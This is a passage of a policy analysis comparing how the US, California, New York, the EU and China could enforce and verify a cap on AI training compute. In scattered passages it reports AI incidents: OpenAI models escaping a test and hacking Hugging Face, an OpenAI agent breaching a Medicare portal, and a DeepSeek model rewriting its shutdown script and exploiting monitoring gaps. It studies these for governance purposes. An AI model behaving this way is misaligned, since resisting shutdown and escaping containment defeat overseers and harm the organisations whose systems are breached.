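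Six days after the order, members of Congress sent Commerce a letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office, asking whether it would follow the consultation procedures in the export statute if it applied such controls generally. The head of the export control bureau told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The company Legion Legaltech had sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, leaving the courts little time to consider the case.

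The order therefore worked partly because Anthropic chose to obey and negotiate. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting, so it was willing to sue the government, but a lawsuit over the models might have taken longer than the talks. Another company, or one that expected a permanent ban, might have asked a judge to suspend the order, and judging by the published arguments, it would have had a reasonable chance of success.

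### Voluntary testing under pressure

Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump had signed an order on testing, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It tells agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of hacking ability. Companies may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in its section on these models authorises mandatory licensing.

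The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes several gaps in a voluntary scheme. A developer may refuse to take part, the definition may leave out models that matter, and 30 days may be too short to find a danger. The tests also focus on hacking, so a model that could help design a pathogen might not qualify.

OpenAI had planned an open launch for its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, but at the government's request it gave them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. OpenAI said the arrangement should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

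Critics on the left and right concluded that Washington now had a licensing system in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI must have noticed what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes the scheme as involuntary preapproval. The timing supports them, though OpenAI may have had its own reasons for staying on good terms with the government.

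Just Security argues that officials could not have ordered companies to wait for approval, because courts would quickly have blocked a compulsory permit system that no statute supported. Companies nonetheless wait for an approval that no published law requires, which resembles Chinese model filing. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but kept it secret. On 9 September, a group of organisations asked for its release in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

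### The September accord

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. SpaceX has since made the commitments for xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, an internal team checks those controls, an outside auditor assesses them, and independent board members oversee the whole arrangement.

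The accord created no new legal duties, though Trump described it as morally binding. At first it set no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. The auditors have no stated deadline for finishing their work.

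The accord covers training, which most of the Chinese rules do not. But a company will choose and pay its own auditor, and an auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to be lenient. American accounting firms have the same incentive, and after the Enron scandal Congress created a public board to inspect them. No equivalent board inspects AI auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit them. Desai's company sells AI assurance and could gain from stricter rules on who may do the work.

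### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without an AI-specific law. If a company advertised safeguards it didn't have, the FTC could treat the advertising as deceptive. The same reasoning might eventually apply to a company that publicly broke its promises under the accord.

The FTC confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each 50-page demand covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on the day the company was presenting its shares to investors. Anthropic warned that the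 investigation could be costly and force it to change its models' design.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it obtains an order about future conduct and seeks fines if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to such an order on privacy in 2011. In 2018 a whistleblower and journalists revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data on tens of millions of users. Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty in 2019, almost eight years after the first settlement.

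### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the draft treaty's cap. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, issue a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious risks. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which can't exceed $1 million per violation.

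A company with $40 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million about every 13 minutes, so the fine alone would deter little. The publication duty may matter more. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said in September that OpenAI had released its Astra models without the risk assessments it had promised to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could make its case by comparing OpenAI's public commitments with what the company had published, without inspectors or secret documents.

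SB 53, California's first AI safety law, did not cover a serious incident during the summer, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The law defines critical incidents largely by death, injury or catastrophic harm, which can leave out a break-in that hurts nobody.

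California nevertheless announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in August and served a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). In mid-November it sued, alleging that OpenAI had knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and had misled the public (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Three months from investigation to lawsuit is quick for a democracy, though a judgment could take years.

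New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the state has not yet enforced it. It will give large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature originally voted for fines ten times as large.

### Washington against the states

The Trump administration wants to replace state AI laws with lighter federal rules. In December 2025 the president ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and revived the idea of withholding some federal funds from them, as Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2025) explains. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration has to win in court or persuade Congress to override it.

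Congress has been reluctant to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ban on enforcing them. Opposition from members of both parties also delayed the December order, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). In 2026 the White House again proposed overriding state laws, in a framework that AGORA listed in July as not enacted.

In November, while California was still working out how to apply SB 53, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argued that the state's choices would affect AI governance far beyond its borders. The dispute between California and the president makes the law's future uncertain, which weakens its effect on companies that might have to invest for years to comply. It also shows that a state can keep enforcing a rule the president opposes, whereas China's central government can suspend a local experiment at any time.

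### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closer than any American law to giving regulators the information they would need to enforce a compute cap. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it, so the duty can begin before training ends. Developers of such models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft.

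The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself, with access to source code if necessary. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. The maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $40 billion in revenue, that would be $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times the California maximum. Refusing access or supplying misleading information can also lead to a fine. Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in EU courts.

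These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In July 2026 the EU also postponed most of its rules on high-risk uses of AI. Systems used in areas such as hiring and credit scoring now have until December 2027, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices has until August 2028. The delay left the duties on general-purpose models in place, so it matters less for a treaty than for people refused a job or a loan by an AI system. It still shows how easily a deadline can move, since it came a year after dozens of European chief executives publicly asked for a two-year pause.

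| Instrument | Maximum penalty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal testing framework | None | In use but unpublished |
| Export control letter | Prison for wilful violations | Used in June, lifted after 18 days |
| FTC powers | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it | Two companies under investigation |
| White House accord | None | First deadlines on 31 December |
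| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts in January 2027 |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Fines possible since August |

### How violations come to light

Regulators in democracies learn a lot from people who don't work for them. An employee may tell a journalist about a violation, and the article may lead to an investigation. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board the two companies shared. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. The test had happened about a year and a half earlier.

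Until Vox exposed the practice in May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. SB 53 now gives legal protection to some employees who speak out, and the EU's AI Office opened a channel for anonymous reports in November 2025.

Courts can force a company to hand over internal documents to its opponent in a lawsuit. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made years of the founders' private emails public, though they concerned control of the company more than safety. Under securities law, a company that sells shares to the public must disclose facts that matter to investors, and its directors can be personally liable for a false statement. This gives them a strong incentive to be accurate, but the disclosure rules cover only risks to investors and don't apply to most private companies.

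Together, these channels are more likely to reveal a secret violation than any one of them alone. If each of five independent channels had a 15% chance of revealing it within a year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. In practice, the channels often rely on the same insider, so the true chance would be lower. A project with a few loyal staff and no outside investors could escape all five.

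### The Medicare breach and METR's review

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government learned of it only in September, according to the Australian magazine *Information Age*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

For about three months, no journalist, court or whistleblower alerted the Australian government to the breach. The delay is especially worrying because the victim was a friendly government with its own cybersecurity agency. SB 53 could not have prevented the delay, because companies send the incident reports it requires to California. Journalists, courts and whistleblowers would find it even harder to protect the draft treaty's cap, because a forbidden training run could finish in far less than three months. Mackenzie Arnold of the legal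 institute LawAI concluded from the recent incidents that voluntary reports were insufficient and called for mandatory reporting and powers to investigate.

Anthropic's case went better. In August the company published a report on the risks of its models. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the report and concluded in November that it had understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. With access to internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

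Five days after METR published that estimate, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. METR's work may have prompted the admission, but the company was also preparing to sell shares and had legal reasons to be careful.

METR, an outside evaluator, corrected a leading developer, Anthropic, within three months on a technical question that few regulators could have answered. But METR saw the data because Anthropic gave it access, and Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. A company with something to hide could have refused access. Most of the benefit of outside evaluation would disappear unless a law gave evaluators a right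 of access.

### Where democratic enforcement is weak

AI companies can try to change the rules and influence who writes them. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Its replacement, SB 53, was less strict, and lawmakers weakened it further after industry lobbying, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). Among other changes, they removed a requirement for outside audits. In 2025, investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund with more than $100 million. The fund then campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress.

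AI companies do not always push for weaker rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. OpenAI had opposed California's SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the Hugging Face hack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also published its own proposal for a federal framework in June, the same week its chief executive met congressional leaders. A government that relies on companies to draft its rules may get workable ones, but it will probably hear less about the options those companies dislike.

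Firms can also resist regulation by suing. Since 2024, American courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so a regulator that uses an old statute to cover AI runs a greater risk of losing in court. Rules on publishing models also raise free speech questions. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that a series of rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. A clear statute would help, but courts might still strike down parts of it.

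A change of government can end a policy in a day. President Biden's 2023 order on AI made companies report any training run above 10²⁶ operations, which is close to the reporting a treaty would need. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. In May 2025 his administration announced it would drop a rule that would have put some model weights on the export control list.

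Technical staff are scarce as well. The EU's AI Office had about 125 employees in 2025, and many of them worked on promoting AI or on other parts of the law. The Congressional Research Service notes that Trump's June order relied on existing budgets and did not make clear who would do some of the technical work. AI companies can usually pay specialists much more than governments can.

Washington has a conflict of interest similar to Beijing's because it depends economically on its AI firms. A few days after the testing order, Trump told security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, so the government is a major customer of the companies it polices. Rozenshtein thought officials wanted to settle with Anthropic quickly because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry.

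Political favouritism could do more damage than leniency. The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict models from other companies with similar hacking abilities, and the defence secretary celebrated the action against Anthropic. If companies believe punishment depends on their relations with the president, they will invest in those relations instead of safety. Officials may have had good reasons to treat Fable differently, but they did not publish enough evidence for anyone to judge.

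### Whether law lasts longer

Defenders of democratic enforcement reply that statutes outlast the leaders who want them. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each change of president had a 50% chance of ending an executive order and a 10% chance of ending a statute, the order would have a 12.5% chance of surviving three changes and the statute about 73%. Biden's reporting duty ended because it was imposed by executive order, while SB 53, a statute, has so far survived a hostile president.

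The best precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors enter private chemical plants. The United States ratified it in 1997, and Congress passed a law the next year that lets officials get a warrant if a company refuses entry. Inspections of private American plants began only in 2000 but have continued under presidents of both parties, even though the chemical industry is rich and good at lobbying. But the industry had supported the treaty, and the inspections did not stop it from making its most profitable products.

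Law can also restrain leaders in a democracy. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that an emergency-powers statute did not allow the president to impose tariffs, striking down a central part of his economic policy. No Chinese court could overrule Xi Jinping in this way. But the protection was slow, as the ruling came about a year after the first of those tariffs.

Courts are much better at stopping a leader from acting than at making one act. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. Trump repeatedly told officials not to enforce it, and TikTok stayed available for a year until a deal closed. A president who disliked a compute cap could also tell officials not to enforce it, even if Congress had made it law.

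Congress could reduce that danger by letting others enforce the cap. Since 1970, the Clean Air Act has let private citizens sue polluters, and sue the federal regulator if it fails to carry out a duty the law requires. A similar provision for AI would let a state or a watchdog group go to court when the federal government did not. They would still need to know that a company had exceeded the cap, so the law would also have to give them access to records of large training runs.

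## Whether outsiders can tell if firms comply

If China signed a treaty capping training runs, the treaty could collapse even if every Chinese company obeyed it. If the US government believed the companies were cheating, it would have little reason to stop American companies that pressed to resume training above the cap. China's enforcement would reassure its treaty partners only if they could see some evidence of it.

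### What a report of compliance is worth

If the Chinese government would announce that its companies are complying whether or not they are, the announcement is not evidence of compliance. An American official who thought compliance 70% likely before the announcement should still think it 70% likely afterward.

Now suppose that journalists, employees and outside researchers would together expose a violation 60% of the time within a year, and would never raise a false alarm. A year passes and they report nothing. This silence was certain if the companies complied, and had a 40% chance if they did not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance that they complied is now

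0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.7 / 0.82 ≈ 85%

If the same sources would expose only 10% of violations, their silence would raise the figure to just 72%. An official who wanted 80% confidence before staying in the treaty would stay in the first case and leave in the second. This would happen even if Chinese companies had complied fully in both cases, so secrecy hurts an honest government too. For their silence to raise the official's confidence to 95%, the sources would have to expose about 88% of violations.

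Real sources also make mistakes. If they wrongly accused compliant companies in one year out of ten, an accusation would lower the official's estimate to 28%, which would make it serious evidence but far from proof.

A government's own reports are some evidence of compliance if it sometimes admits violations. If Beijing would publicise 30% of violations itself, a report of no violations would raise the official's estimate of compliance from 70% to 77%. The CAC does name companies that break its content rules, including ByteDance. But embarrassing a company over missing labels does Beijing little harm, while announcing that a national champion had broken the compute cap would mean admitting that China had broken the treaty.

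### What the Chinese authorities publish

The algorithm registry lists each algorithm's name, category, purpose and filing number, the organisation behind it and the product that uses it. Pi and colleagues found that the CAC publishes only approved filings, in batches of Word documents with no search tool, so they had to compile the entries themselves. Officials do not publish the security assessments or technical details, so an outsider can confirm that DeepSeek filed an algorithm but cannot see what risks it reported.

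Pi and colleagues compare China's system with Britain's register of algorithms used by public bodies, a searchable website that had about 80 entries by 2025. It includes impact assessments and steps to reduce risk, but nobody has to approve an entry before a department uses the tool, and there is no penalty for leaving one out. Chinese officials check a lot but publish less than the British do. A treaty partner would need information that someone had both checked and published.

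State-affiliated researchers publish a bit more. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) released full results from its security tests of code-writing models for the first time, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. It rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". According to another newsletter, ChinAI, CAICT anonymised most of the results it reported. For example, CAICT wrote that harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% under manipulative prompts, but did not name the model. Foreigners can learn that some Chinese models have serious weaknesses, but often not which models.

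Beijing may know less about whether its AI firms comply than outsiders assume. In an interview summarised by ChinAI, the Chinese law professor Zhang Linghan said that the country's rules on frontier AI do not require regular red teaming and depend mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government". If so, Beijing's assurances to foreign governments would often be based on what the companies had reported.

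### Who could expose a violation

An employee in China may receive a reward for reporting a violation to the authorities but may commit a crime by telling a foreign journalist about it. China widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover any documents or data related to national security and interests. A 2024 revision of the state secrets law added "work secrets", meaning information that is not a state secret but could cause harm if it leaked. Neither law clearly defines what it covers, so a cautious engineer would have to assume that it covers the details of a large training run.

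Independent investigators face similar risks. In March 2023 Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American company that vets businesses for investors, and detained five Chinese employees. Soon afterwards they raided Capvision, which connected clients with industry experts. Both companies gathered information from people who knew an industry, much as an outside auditor of AI companies would have to.

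Chinese journalists investigate companies, and Caixin followed the Manus affair closely. But editors must obey censorship orders, and the Committee to Protect Journalists counted 50 journalists in Chinese prisons in December 2024, more than in any other country. Warnings about public safety can also bring punishment. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for telling colleagues about a new illness, which turned out to be Covid-19. Central investigators told the police to withdraw the reprimand only after he had died of the disease.

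These limits make the 60% in the example look far too high for China. No one has measured the true figure, and it probably varies a lot with the number of people involved. Foreign reporters learned of private instructions about Nvidia chips, but those instructions had reached many suppliers, and a training run known to 30 engineers would be much easier to hide.

### What the laboratories publish about safety

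Chinese developers publish safety results for few of the models they release. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 of them. Nine models, or about 1% of the total, had a result available by launch.

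The companies may have tested many of the others privately. The count also includes years when few developers anywhere published safety tests, and there is no equivalent American count. The 3.6% alone therefore does not show that Chinese companies are unusually secretive.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compares countries. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026, and seven experts used it to grade them. The overall score is on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

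| Company | Country | Overall score | Grade for sharing information | Dangerous-capability results for its main model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | B+ | Detailed |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | B− | Detailed |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | 2.01 | B− | Detailed |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | Detailed |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | 0.88 | D | One hacking score, not presented as a safety test |
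| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D | None |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | D | Some, with none on automated AI research |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | D− | None |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | D− | None |

The four companies that published the most are all based in democracies, but so are two of the three with the lowest scores. A free press and independent courts evidently do not make a company publish its safety tests. They may still make scandals more likely to become public, which the index was not designed to measure.

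The institute warns that companies control what they disclose, so it is hard to distinguish a company that hides its safety work from one that does none. It also suggests that Chinese companies make fewer voluntary promises partly because they deal with regulators instead. The comparison is therefore much better evidence of how much outsiders can see than of how safe the companies are. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) had already found a wide gap between the top three companies and the rest, and attributed part of it to limited disclosure. By the summer of 2026, DeepSeek's and xAI's grades had both fallen from D to F.

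AI companies in China and elsewhere have a mixed record of keeping promises to publish. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of them had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories they list (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). They also cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, which found that three of 13 Chinese developers had published risk evaluations. Some Chinese institutions publish more. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published both a plan for reducing risks and the results of its own tests.

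On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek will now decide separately whether to offer a model online and whether to publish its weights, so it could approve the first and refuse the second. It will also compare each candidate with the strongest open model available and with leading closed ones. Outsiders can now criticise DeepSeek if it breaks its own policy, as they can with American companies. But the policy is not evidence of how a model performed in tests, and DeepSeek itself decides whether a model has met it.

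About a week earlier, Concordia AI had published tests in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. It did this 40% of the time without the provider's safety filters and 12% of the time with them. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had reported in October that a Chinese safety group found stronger controls than in earlier DeepSeek models, but that the latest one could exploit gaps in monitoring. Chinese researchers can evidently publish embarrassing findings about a national champion, at least about the behaviour of a model that is already public.

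### What open weights reveal

Publishing a model's weights gives outsiders a check that most leading American companies do not offer. In October, Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that until Moonshot released the model's weights, nobody outside the company could verify its claims about reducing the model's hacking ability. Moonshot released the weights in early November. Since then, anyone with enough chips has been able to test the model without the company's permission and publish the results.

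Published weights also reveal a model's size, and some Chinese developers disclose the rest of what an outsider needs to estimate computing power. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek wrote that the model used 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The approximation C ≈ 6 × N × D then gives

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

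That is more than three times the draft treaty's cap. DeepSeek also reported about 2.8 million hours of chip time. If both figures are right, each chip averaged about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly a third of its top speed, which is normal for a large training run. The two figures are therefore consistent, though a careful firm could fabricate figures that fit together this way.

DeepSeek had no reason to lie about its training, because no rule limited it. A treaty that capped compute would give companies a reason to understate their token counts or stop publishing altogether. The treaty might therefore end the openness that makes Chinese models easy to study today and that was supposed to help verify compliance.

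### Whether democracies keep agreements better

Political scientists have studied how well different kinds of government keep other agreements, with mixed results. In *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), Beth Simmons used data on 133 countries from 1966 to 1997 to study which governments broke an International Monetary Fund rule after accepting it. The rule, which countries choose when to accept, bars them from restricting payments for ordinary foreign trade or running several exchange rates at once. Governments with a stronger rule of law broke it less often. Among governments with a similar rule of law, more democratic ones did no better, and may have done worse.

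Elections can give a government a reason to break a promise, for instance when voters want protection during a currency crisis. The result on the rule of law is some evidence against the strong claim, which treats China's weak courts as an advantage. But the monetary rule restrains governments, whereas a compute cap would require them to restrain companies, so the study is more useful for predicting whether a government will want to keep its promise than for predicting whether it can make a company comply.

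Climate policy is a closer parallel in this respect, since companies and households produce most emissions. In *National Institutions and Global Public Goods* (2009), Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer studied 185 countries from 1990 to 2004. They found that democracies made stronger political commitments, such as ratifying climate agreements, but that democracy's effect on emissions was ambiguous. This gap between promises and results is a reason to doubt that a democracy's signature on an AI treaty would be enough. But cutting emissions means changing a whole economy, while a compute cap could leave most businesses alone.

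Such comparisons are difficult because countries choose which agreements to join. Suppose that 90 of 100 democracies sign a treaty and 72 of them comply, a rate of 80%. Of 100 autocracies, only the 30 that already meet its terms sign, and 27 comply, a rate of 90%. The autocracies look more reliable only because the 70 that do not meet the terms did not sign.

Selection can also work the other way, with worse offenders more likely to join a treaty. *Political Institutions and Human Rights* (James Vreeland, 2008) found that dictatorships with several political parties tend to torture more than other dictatorships, and are also more likely to join the UN convention against torture.

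In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein reanalysed Simmons's data and concluded that much of the good behaviour of countries under the monetary rule came from differences that existed before they accepted it. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year by comparing similar countries that had and had not accepted the rule, and still found an effect. Neither result transfers easily to AI, because an AI treaty could not leave China out if China found the terms inconvenient. Pressure to join would bring in reluctant members, which are rare among countries that join voluntarily.

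### Whether democracies report more honestly

The evidence favours democracies more clearly on openness. *Democracy and Transparency* (Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland, 2011) measured openness by how much economic data was missing from the World Bank's records for each country. Democracies supplied more data, even after adjusting for income and lasting differences between countries. In 2014 the same researchers turned the idea into an index based on 240 statistics for 125 countries from 1980 to 2010.

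When a government doesn't publish a figure, it may be hiding something or it may have too few statisticians. China has plenty of statisticians, but it stopped publishing its youth unemployment rate in August 2023, after the rate reached a record 21.3%. It resumed in January 2024 with a new method that excluded students and produced a lower rate.

*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Luis Martínez, 2022) checks official growth figures against light at night, which usually increases as an economy grows and which satellites can measure without the government's help. The study covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. For the same increase in light, more authoritarian governments reported higher growth. The results suggest that autocracies overstate annual growth by as much as 35%, so a government might report 5.4% when the economy really grew by 4%.

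Martínez found that differences between countries in how much light growth produces, for example because their industries differ, did not explain the pattern. The exaggeration was concentrated in figures that the government supplies itself, such as investment, and did not show up in foreign trade, where other countries keep their own records. This is encouraging for a treaty because it suggests autocracies exaggerate less when someone else can check.

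Economists disagree about whether China overstates its growth. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) used tax records and other data to estimate that official figures overstated growth after 2008 by nearly two percentage points a year. In 2017, another group of economists used satellite data on night lights to argue that official figures might understate growth. If specialists with satellite data and tax records disagree about how fast an economy grew, foreign officials would have trouble judging a report about secret training runs from the report alone.

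### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union is the most extreme case of hidden violations. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of the three governments responsible for the treaty's official documents. It then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of workers, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

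In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB seized hospital records. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

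The Soviet government could have shut any of these laboratories with a single order. The closed cities, travel limits and secret police that gave it this control also helped it keep their work secret. Strong control of companies would likewise help the Chinese government stop a training run or hide one.

China is much more open than the Soviet Union was. Its AI engineers change jobs, publish papers and often have friends abroad. The Soviet state also ran the weapons programme itself, so the case is a better guide to a secret government project than to a company deceiving its regulators.

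### Secrecy in democracies

Democracies also keep information about AI testing secret. The Information reported that in November 2026 the Trump administration was still refusing to release its framework for testing AI models. Its tests of the models' hacking ability are classified. A Chinese official could therefore learn little from either about whether American firms comply.

The companies also control what others may publish about them, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's review. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers on transparency about test results, and the scores ranged from 0% to 77%. None of the 12 promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

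In these cases, though, outsiders at least know that something is missing. METR disclosed the redactions, and American groups publicly demanded the framework. Such pressure can bring out more information later and show a foreign government where to look.

Exposure can still take a long time. The US National Security Agency had been collecting Americans' phone records in bulk for more than a decade when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents about it in 2013. An American project to train a forbidden model in a secret government laboratory might stay hidden just as long. The difference between the two systems is therefore larger for private companies, which have to worry about investors, courts and former employees, than for military programmes.

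### Checks that rely less on openness

Supporters of a treaty can reply that a closed society matters less if inspectors can check the chips, the electricity and the buildings. The Soviet Union provides good evidence for this as well. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and Moscow cheated on a huge scale. But under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched what left it. The two sides had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles by 1991. The government was equally authoritarian in both cases, but outsiders could verify only the missile treaty, which had inspections and covered weapons that are much easier to count than germs.

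Some checks on AI exist today, though no treaty uses them.

| Check | What outsiders could learn | Position in late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images of buildings, cooling and power lines | Where the largest data centres are and roughly how much power they can use | In use | Small sites and what the chips are doing |
| Export and sales records | How many foreign chips enter a country legally | In use | Smuggled chips and chips made in China |
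| Tests of open-weight models | What a published model can do | In use | Models that companies keep private |
| Location checks on chips | Whether a chip is near where its owner says it is | Software exists | Needs the owner's cooperation |
| Tamper-proof logs of what chips compute | Whether a cluster has run a large training job | Research and proposals | Chips without the logs |
| Foreign inspectors in AI data centres | Whether declared chips and uses are real | Proposal | Undeclared sites |

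A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. No signal can travel faster than light, at about 300,000 kilometres per second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Nvidia announced software for locating chips in December 2025, but customers choose whether to install it. Beijing may resist such features in American products. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had tracking functions or hidden ways to shut them down.

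*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to see what chips are doing. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights it holds in memory. Inspectors would pick chips at random and read the fingerprints, and the owner would have to show which training run had produced them. Inspectors could then repeat small parts of that run to check the owner's account.

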